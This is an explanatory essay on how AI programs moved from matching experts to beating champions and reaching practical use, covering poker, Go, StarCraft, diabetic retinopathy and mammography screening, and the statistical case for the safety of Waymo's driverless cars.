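Claudico's most noticeable habit was making odd bets. It sometimes bet a tenth of the pot, and sometimes 20,000 chips to win a pot of 500. It also often opened by matching the big blind without raising, which a popular strategy book had called a losing play. These apparent mistakes weren't necessarily bad bets, since the professionals' own analysis suggested that Claudico had made money on the hands it opened without raising.

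The more serious errors came from the way Claudico handled its opponents' bets. If a person bet an amount that wasn't in the simplified game, Claudico treated it as one of the two nearest amounts that were. For a bet of size x between permitted sizes A and B, all measured as fractions of the pot, the chance of treating it as A was

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

Suppose a player bets 100 into a pot of 500, so x is 0.2, and the nearest permitted choices are no bet (A = 0) and a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25). The formula gives 0.05 / 0.3, so Claudico would ignore the bet one time in six and act as though the pot were smaller than it was.

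Such errors could grow during a hand. In one, Claudico folded after putting in about 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because its strategy was based on having put in only about 7,000. It needed roughly a 25% chance of winning to justify continuing, and it had about 33% against the opponent's actual cards. In another hand, it treated a small raise as no raise, which the formula gave only a 3% chance of happening. It later folded a strong hand after putting in three-quarters of its chips. More bet sizes would have reduced the errors but made the simplified game too large to solve.

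Libratus, its successor, dealt with this problem by calculating a new strategy during play, usually from the third betting round onwards, as Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. When an opponent made an unexpected bet, Libratus calculated a response to that exact amount. This response was meant to leave the opponent no better off than if they had made one of the expected bets.

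The researchers tested the method on a small version of poker, where they could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. Rounding bets to the nearest expected size let such an opponent win 1.465 big blinds per hand. The new method cut this to 0.119 big blinds.

They also tested versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program:

| Version of Libratus | Average win per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
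| --- | --- |
| Strategy calculated in advance | −8 ± 15 |
| The same strategy without its least likely late-round actions | 18 ± 21 |
| New calculations during play, using only bet sizes its opponent expected | 59 ± 28 |
| New calculations during play, using other bet sizes too | 63 ± 28 |

The calculations during play made a large difference, while the unexpected bet sizes added little that the test could detect.

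Claudico had also recalculated its strategy, but only in the last betting round, and it assumed that its opponents had played as its own strategy predicted. Brown and Sandholm call this approach unsafe because opponents can exploit the assumption. In one small version of poker, the approach raised the amount a perfect opponent could win from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Even so, Polk thought the last round was the strongest part of Claudico's play. The professionals had evidently not found the weakness in time to use it.

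People are often good at finding weaknesses over a long match. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives the example of PsOpti, a limit poker program from 2002. Its unusual style confused most players, but the professional Gautam Rao beat it by exploiting its failure to adapt to its opponents. Libratus's engineers used their opponents' probing to improve the program. Each night, Libratus identified the unexpected bet sizes the professionals had used most in the first betting round and calculated better responses for the next day.

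In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists, two of whom had also played Claudico. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.0002. Claudico had lost by about 92 thousandths per hand. The two human teams differed, so the gap of 239 thousandths is only a rough measure of how much the programs improved.

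### Go: 2015 to 2017

Go programs spent decades at amateur level. The first dates from 1968, and AI Impacts thinks programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987, although there is little good evidence because they rarely played in tournaments. AlphaGo then improved very quickly. Silver and colleagues give these ratings for its successive versions:

| Version | Notable result | Rating |
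| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, May 2017 | Beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Beat AlphaGo Master in 89 of 100 games | 5,185 |

That is a gain of about 2,040 points in two years, while chess programs took 49 years to gain about 2,100. However, the Go ratings rely heavily on games between programs and may exaggerate how much each version would have improved against people.

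For the version that played Lee, DeepMind used larger networks and trained one of them on games played by a stronger program. Master and Zero used a single network to choose moves and judge positions, which added about 600 points in the test described earlier. The engineers changed several things between versions, so the table can't show how much each change contributed.

Lee won only the fourth game (Tyson, 2016). He played a move that AlphaGo had given a very low probability, and AlphaGo responded with a series of poor moves. A human professional can also lose after a surprise, but some of these moves looked pointless even to much weaker players. Master later won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. This suggests it was much less prone to such errors, although the games were fast and gave its opponents little time to look for weaknesses.

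### Weaknesses that remained

A program can beat the champion and still make mistakes that no strong human would. Researchers have trained programs to find positions that superhuman Go programs misjudge. In some of these positions, the superhuman program fails to detect that its opponent is about to capture a large group of its stones. A good amateur would see the danger, and people have learned to beat some superhuman programs by creating such positions.

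Poker researchers found similar weaknesses in programs that did well against ordinary opponents. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports tests of Hyperborean, a strong no-limit program from 2014, against a method designed to find and exploit its errors. The method won between 721 and 4,675 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bets it could make. At the upper end, Hyperborean lost far more than it would have by folding every hand, which loses 750, the average of the two compulsory bets.

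Unlike such tests, a match against the champion measures how often a program beats an opponent who plays well in the usual way. It may miss errors that such an opponent has no reason to look for, and it covers only a tiny share of possible positions.

### StarCraft and fair comparisons

In StarCraft II, players build armies and command them in real time, so victory depends on speed as well as strategy. AlphaStar, another DeepMind program, first beat professionals in December 2018. Many observers objected that it won because it could give commands faster and more accurately than any person. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thinks they were mostly right, though he found the comparison harder than it looks.

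DeepMind then limited a later version to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, this version outperformed 99.8% of players. The remaining one in 500, who played as well or better, include the champions. The 2018 victory is therefore a reasonable date for when AI beat professionals, but not for when it played more strategically than the best person.

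### How far the pattern extends

For Watson, no-limit poker and Go, getting from expert play to beating the champion took about one to two years. For chess it took at least nine. The whole process could still be slow. Go programs took about 28 years to get from beginner level to beating a professional, then only 19 more months to beat the top-ranked player.

The exact intervals deserve little weight because their starting points differ. The poker row begins with Claudico's loss to specialists, while the chess row begins with a win over a grandmaster. If the poker row began when a program first beat no-limit specialists, its interval would be zero.

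These tasks also had advantages that most work lacks. The rules of chess, Go and poker determine who has won, and programs can play as many practice games as their developers' computing budgets allow. Watson couldn't practise that way, but its team had thousands of old clues with known answers. The engineers could therefore test each change quickly and keep the ones that worked.

The choice of games may also bias the record. Companies have more reason to organise and publicise a match when they expect their machine to win. A game in which programs reached expert level and then stopped improving would have no famous victory, so it would probably be missing from tables like the one above.

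## Medical image reading: from matching specialists to clinical use

Developers can show a chess program's strength through the games it wins, but for a program that reads medical images, they have to compare it with doctors, get a regulator's permission, and fit it into a clinic's routine. The best records of how long these steps take come from screening for diabetic retinopathy and breast cancer.

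### Retinopathy: 1996 to 2016

Johnson (2018), in the AI Impacts page *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, writes that the first program to detect the disease automatically dates from 1996. Johnson set the human level at the average score of 14 ophthalmologists, each compared with the pooled opinion of several experts.

The table applies the reported rates to 1,000 imaginary patients, of whom 80 have disease that needs a referral.

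| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 9 | 152 |
| A program from 2007 | 86% | 77% | 11 | 212 |
| A program from 2013 | 97% | 59% | 2 | 377 |
| Average ophthalmologist | 82% | 95% | 14 | 46 |
| Google, 2016, threshold set for few false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% | 8 | 17 |
| Google, 2016, threshold set for few misses | 97.5% | 93.4% | 2 | 61 |

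The early programs missed fewer cases than the doctors but raised several times as many false alarms. Google's program was the first to do better on both measures, though only at the first of its two thresholds. The figures come from different photographs and different answer keys, so small differences between rows mean little. Johnson says crossing the human range took "around ten years", but the dates on Johnson's page are twenty years apart. Those twenty years cover only the top of the human range, because the 1996 program was already close to expert level.

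Google's own part of the work took much less time. A small team started on the problem in 2015, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) reports that 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded 128,175 photographs between May and December 2015, each three to seven times. The engineers took a network that had already learned to sort ImageNet photographs and trained it on these grades. In January and February 2016 they tested it against the majority verdict of seven or eight ophthalmologists.

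### How disagreement between specialists limits the labels

Krause and colleagues' later work with three retina specialists, described at the start, showed where some of the errors in majority verdicts came from. Dust on a camera lens can look like a microaneurysm, and the specialists often disagreed about which was which. They also started with different ideas of where one grade ended and the next began. Many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more exact definitions, though all three said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

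The 2016 network scored an AUC of 0.952 for moderate or worse disease against the specialists' majority vote, but 0.942 against their consensus after discussion. Sharper images alone raised the AUC against the consensus to 0.960. Krause and colleagues reached 0.986 with other changes, including more training photographs and a newer network design. The consensus grades that guided these choices covered only about 0.2% of the development photographs. Nobody trained a comparable network without those grades, so we don't know how much they contributed on their own.

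The choice of grading criteria can matter even more. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes a test of the IDx-DR system on Dutch patients with diabetes. The system caught 91% of the cases that needed referral under one set of criteria and 68% under another.

Disagreement among the experts who write the answer key can also hide further progress. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that IDx-DR had scored an AUC of 0.980 in the laboratory. The experts varied so much in their answers that this score was statistically indistinguishable from a perfect program's.

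### The first autonomous system

IDx-DR was designed to work without a doctor. It uses four photographs to report, within seconds, whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs to see an eye specialist. Its developers tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care practices in the United States between January and July 2017.

The trial was much closer to ordinary use than a laboratory test. The practices' own staff, none of whom had photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training. An outside company locked the software so that the developers couldn't adjust it. For the reference standard, a specialist centre graded wider, three-dimensional pictures and separate scans of the retina, all taken by expert photographers.

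IDx-DR caught 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. An almost identical version had caught 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues describe several ways the trial was a harder test, which likely explain some of the drop. The graders' pictures were sharper than the program's and covered more than twice as much of the retina. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, while laboratory collections tend to leave out difficult cases.

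The result also depends on which patients the trial could analyse. Forty could not be analysed because they had no completed grading from the specialist centre. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The program detected proliferative disease, the most advanced form, in all 16 analysed patients who had it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in any field of medicine. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, the manufacturer unusually accepts legal liability for the system's results.

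### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos away to be read, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's system could return a result in less than ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is based on visits to 11 clinics over eight months, where researchers watched nurses use the system.

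The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its designers had made it reject poor photographs because they might hide signs of disease. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the eye was healthy. The system also had to upload every image, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in its first two hours.

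The team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the trip was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This change in deployment spared patients unnecessary trips without making the network more accurate.

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the network on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked the same images. The network and the specialists each correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients, so accuracy was not the network's main problem.

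### Later evidence from India and England

By 2025 Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people in India. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), ophthalmologists regraded a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. Among the photographs it could grade, the system identified 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases. It graded the other 3.0% of these cases as moderate, which still led to a referral.

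Image quality remained a problem. The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the ophthalmologists found only 13.1% impossible to grade. It rejected about a third of the photographs from patients over 60, perhaps because cataracts and similar clouding are more common at that age. The engineers could lower the quality threshold, but the system would then have to grade worse photographs.

Products with regulatory approval can perform very differently. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), invited the makers of 25 systems to a test on 202,886 screening visits in London. Eight took part, and neither Google nor the maker of IDx-DR was among them. Depending on the system, they caught 83.7% to 98.7% of the disease that needed referral and raised false alarms on 4.3% to 61.4% of patients with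 no visible retinopathy. A system with a false alarm rate near the top of that range would save human graders much less work.

The first human grader caught 96.4% of cases of active proliferative disease, and the systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of proliferative disease. The comparison favours the human graders, because senior colleagues rechecked every patient in whom the first grader saw disease but only 10% of those the first grader cleared. A case the first grader missed would therefore usually stay in the records as healthy, and a system that found it would be counted as raising a false alarm. Rudnicka and colleagues propose using the systems to clear low-risk patients, with people still grading the rest.

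### Mammography on stored images

*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) points out that most studies of retinopathy systems measure accuracy and few measure patient outcomes. Research on breast cancer screening has done more to measure them.

The use of AI to read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) also began with tests on stored images. Developers compared a program's verdicts with those of radiologists and with the cancers that doctors had eventually found. Google had a system for breast screening by April 2020. That month, the cardiologist Eric Topol told Fortune (2020) that many studies in which AI "outperformed a doctor" were contrived, because in practice a doctor would still review any serious finding.

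Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Bad Medicine Even Worse* raised a different objection to Google's comparison. Screening finds many tumours that would never have become life-threatening, so a program that finds more of them may harm patients by leading to unnecessary treatment.

Stored images can't settle either question. If a program flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared, she won't have had the further tests that would show who was right. A cancer that appears later suggests the program was right, but if none appears, the program may have raised a false alarm or found a tumour that grows very slowly. The records also can't show how radiologists would have responded to the program's advice.

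### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers. The trial therefore measured how well radiologists perform with AI, not how well AI performs alone.

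An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the woman's next screening or within two years of her last.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The trial assigned women to the two groups at random, so the groups should have been alike in other respects. A difference larger than chance would produce can therefore be attributed to how radiologists and AI worked together. But the trial can't separate the effect of using AI to sort mammograms from the effect of using it to help radiologists read them.

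The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI-supported screening, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they narrowly did, but they didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The rise in cancers detected at screening was statistically significant, but it needs some care. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, which makes it possible to estimate the number of cancers from the published rates:

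| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detected at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Total | about 420 | about 355 |

AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards as interval cancers. Similar groups should have had similar numbers of cancers, so without AI, many of the additional ones would presumably have been found only after the follow-up ended, or never. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as in the other group, screening would still have found 78% of its cancers (338 out of 431), so most of the rise in this percentage could have occurred without preventing any interval cancers.

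Two results suggest that the additional detections were useful. The detection rate rose for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, but not for cancers still confined to where they started, which are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48). Longer follow-up would show whether finding the other cancers earlier helped.

### Why accurate advice may not improve decisions

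The Swedish radiologists did at least as well with AI as without it, but in another experiment, seeing an AI system's assessments did not, on average, make radiologists more accurate. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025) is an interview with Alex Moehring, who helped run that experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI system had learned from about 250,000 chest X-rays and was more accurate by itself than about three-quarters of the radiologists.

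The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but by too little, which Moehring calls AI neglect. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's estimate is 1% on the kind of case where it is nearly always right. The radiologist should end up close to 1% but might stop at 10%. That is still an improvement, and the radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that nothing was wrong.

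When the AI was uncertain, its advice made them less accurate. Moehring's explanation is that they treated its assessment as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. An invented case shows how this can mislead:

1. One patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9.
2. A radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds to 1 to 3, a 25% chance.
3. The AI also reports 25%. If it had used separate evidence, the radiologist would be right to triple the odds again, to 1 to 1, or 50%.
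4. If the AI was responding to the same shadow, it has added nothing, and the chance is still 25%.

A similar experiment found that fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that gave its answer a 95% probability, mainly because they were too confident in their own information. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own evidence fairly well but undervalued the AI's. Moehring suggests training people to combine their own estimates with an AI's, or training AI to focus on what people overlook.

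Other doctors have gained from AI advice. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes a study in which ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs for retinopathy, and doctors and AI together did better than either alone. The 2025 review that reported the Dutch result also describes a Spanish study of more than 42,000 patients. General practitioners in that study caught more retinopathy after their clinics introduced an AI tool, but it was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed.

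How a clinic uses the AI's advice probably matters too. In the Swedish trial, the AI's assessment determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, whether or not they agreed with the assessment. IDx-DR avoids the problem at the first stage because it can refer a patient without a doctor accepting its advice first.

### Time spent on accuracy and time spent on everything else

| Stage | Google's retinopathy system | IDx-DR |
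| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching the required accuracy | About a year, 2015 to 2016 | Almost two decades of development |
| Testing in clinics | December 2018 to March 2020 in Thailand | January to July 2017 |
| Permission | Europe, 2018: about two years after matching ophthalmologists | United States, April 2018: about nine months after the trial |
| Use | More than 600,000 patients in India by 2025 | US payment code in 2021; more than 1,000 clinics, according to the maker |

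Google dates the European approval to 2018, while Brant and colleagues say its sister company Verily announced it in 2019. The stages also overlapped, since Google's engineers were still improving the network in 2017.

Improving the accuracy of Google's system took less time than validating it and getting permission to use it. Improving accuracy took far longer for IDx-DR, partly because its developers began before modern neural networks existed. Google's quick improvement also relied heavily on other people's work on image recognition.

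The FDA's permission didn't lead quickly to widespread use. American clinics had no specific billing code for autonomous retinopathy screening until 2021, three years later. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a 2025 review, reports that under 5% of US patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Brant and colleagues cite only 3,440 uses of the billing code in a database that covers 107 million patients, including those without diabetes.

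The Swedish mammography trial took nearly five years from the first woman's enrolment to the publication of its main result. The researchers had to wait up to two years after the last screenings to see which cancers would appear, and a more accurate program would not have shortened that wait. Developers of self-driving cars similarly have to wait until the cars have covered enough distance to prove that they are safe.

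## Driving and the work of removing rare failures

A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986, but the public couldn't ride in a driverless car until 2020. Engineers spent much of that time working on failures too rare to show up in a demonstration. The cars then had to cover many millions of miles before anyone could tell whether they were safer than human drivers.

### From demonstration to public service

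The 1986 date comes from Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later encouraged the field by holding races. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, with an early goal of driving ten 100-mile routes. The table's dates from 2020 to 2024 come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers.

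| Year | Milestone |
| --- | --- |
| 2004 | No vehicle finishes DARPA's first desert race, and the best covers about 7 miles of roughly 140 |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course |
| 2007 | Six vehicles finish a mock city course with traffic |
| 2010 | Google's cars complete their ten long routes |
| 2020 | Waymo offers driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
| 2022–2024 | Waymo expands to San Francisco, Los Angeles and, on a small scale, Austin |
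| June 2026 | Waymo's driverless total reaches 271 million miles |

Karpathy rode in one of Google's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. The public service in Phoenix began six years later and grew slowly at first. Fourteen years after the project began, Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver. It drove the next 270 million in about three and a half years.

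### The march of nines

Karpathy says the delay arises because a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only "the first nine". Engineers then have to reach 99%, 99.9% and so on. Each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and in his experience "every single nine is the same amount of work".

Suppose a car completes 98% of its trips without a failure and engineers want to raise that to 99.99%. They would have to cut failures from 200 in every 10,000 trips to 1, which is about 7.6 halvings (log₂ 200). If each halving took 1.4 years, as it did for image recognition errors between 2012 and 2015, the work would take almost eleven years.

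Karpathy recalled that Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there. That means the failure rate halved every six to nine months, and at that pace the same improvement would take four to six years. His recollection is too vague to support a forecast, but it shows that steady progress can still leave years of work after an impressive demonstration.

The two cars are hard to tell apart in a short demonstration, because even the one that completes 98% of its trips without a failure has an 82% chance of completing ten in a row.

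If a failure means a crash, a self-driving car that succeeds on 99.99% of trips is still worse than the average human driver. American vehicles are in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 300,000 miles. At five miles per trip, that is one crash in about 60,000 trips, so a car that crashed on one trip in 10,000 would crash six times as often as average. Getting from 98% to the human rate would require halving the failure rate about ten times. Developers can tolerate more failures of other kinds, such as a car stopping safely and asking for help.

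### Why each further cut costs so much

Most of the failures left in a mature system come from situations that are individually rare but numerous. A pedestrian might direct traffic with unfamiliar gestures, or a prankster might put a traffic cone on the car's bonnet. For each kind of failure, engineers have to find examples, reproduce the situation in simulation, change the system, and check that the change hasn't made the driving worse in other situations.

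Finding examples takes longer as failures become rarer. Suppose a situation occurs once in a million miles. A test fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week will meet it about once every ten weeks, and will take almost four years to collect 20 examples. Waymo reported driving about 4 million miles a week when it had covered 170 million miles in total. At 4 million miles a week, collecting 20 examples takes five weeks. This is one reason progress may speed up after a service opens.

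Each nine may not take the same amount of work. Suppose a car fails on 10% of its trips, and nine common problems each cause failures on 1% of trips. Fixing all nine raises its success rate to 99%. If the remaining failures come mostly from 90 problems that each affect 0.01% of trips, the next nine requires ten times as many fixes. Karpathy's rule can then hold only if the fixes become easier, or if one improvement, such as a better network for recognising objects, removes many rare problems at once.

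Simulation lets engineers test a car on crashes it would almost never meet on the road. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave, so they can't replace evidence from real roads.

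### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Suppose that a car causes F deaths per mile on average. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, a developer needs enough miles for this chance to fall to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, nF has to be about 3:

miles needed without a death = 3 / F

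Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. They also calculated how far cars would have to drive to prove that they were better than people, allowing for some failures along the way:

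| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show that a car with a 20% lower rate is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives a car that is 20% better an 80% chance of passing the test. For a car that is only 5% better, the distance needed to test its death rate rises to 215 billion miles. The closer a car is to human level, the harder it is to tell whether it is better or worse than human drivers.

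Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet covering 4 million miles a week would drive that distance in about 16 months, but proving a 20% improvement in the death rate would still take it more than 50 years.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles. This doesn't meet the table's standard of proof, which requires no deaths, and the company says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes. The national benchmark also covers motorways and rural roads, and it changes over time. *Driving to Safety* gives a rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles for 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

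Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of low-severity events. But a lower rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a proportionate fall in deaths, because a driverless car might avoid minor collisions and still mishandle a rare, dangerous situation.

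Waymo's published comparisons combine miles from every version of its software, because splitting them by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. The results describe past versions on average better than they describe the newest one, so developers have to judge each new version largely by simulation and other tests before they release it.

### The record against human drivers

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. These results cover 271.3 million driverless miles on ordinary streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts are approximate, calculated from the percentages and differences the company reports.

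| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Even the reduction in serious injuries, which is based on only three crashes, is too large to be due to chance. Allowing for random variation in that count, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

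An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), used data from 56.7 million miles. It found that Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

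IIHS made an independent comparison, though it relied on Waymo's mileage figures and companies' crash reports. Companies had to report even minor contact, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies, 22% met that standard.

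Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing only for random variation in the count, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. It was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

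In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so one crash more or less would greatly change the result.

Waymo's own comparison also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, but Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

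### The crashes that remain

Driverless cars have reduced some types of crash much more than others. These are some of Waymo's figures for crashes with a reported injury:

| Type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
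| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected at the human rate. In most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, the other driver probably hit the Waymo car. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines the mix of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS). This doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). The equivalent human figure is 100. Abrupt braking could lower the ratio by causing more drivers to hit the driverless cars, but Jang found no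 sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The finding about turning crashes is less certain because Jang used a language model to classify the written reports.

Jang also cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human-driven ones in most matched conditions, but about five times as many at dawn and dusk and about twice as many when turning. The data included cars with driver assistance, in which a person is still responsible, so the results may not apply to driverless cars.

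Driverless crashes are less likely to involve an injury partly because about half of them had no passenger in the vehicle. Among the more serious crashes, Jang found that 28% of those with a driverless car involved an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the 38-point gap.

Having no one in the car affects how often a crash injures someone without changing how often cars crash. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is about as large as its reduction in crashes that injure someone, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the safety gain.

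### Which drivers are a fair comparison?

The human averages include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline. A city deciding whether to trust a new technology might reasonably want it to match a sober, attentive driver.

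Waymo defends using average human driving as a benchmark because it shows how replacing ordinary driving would change the number of crashes. It also cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

In simulations, Waymo compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Insurance claims from 25 million driverless miles provide a partial check. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average for all human drivers and 90% fewer than people driving newer cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

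Professional drivers might be a better comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with human-driven Ubers and other ride-hailing cars. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human-driven cars. Waymo says public data on professional drivers are still too limited for a broad comparison across types of crash.

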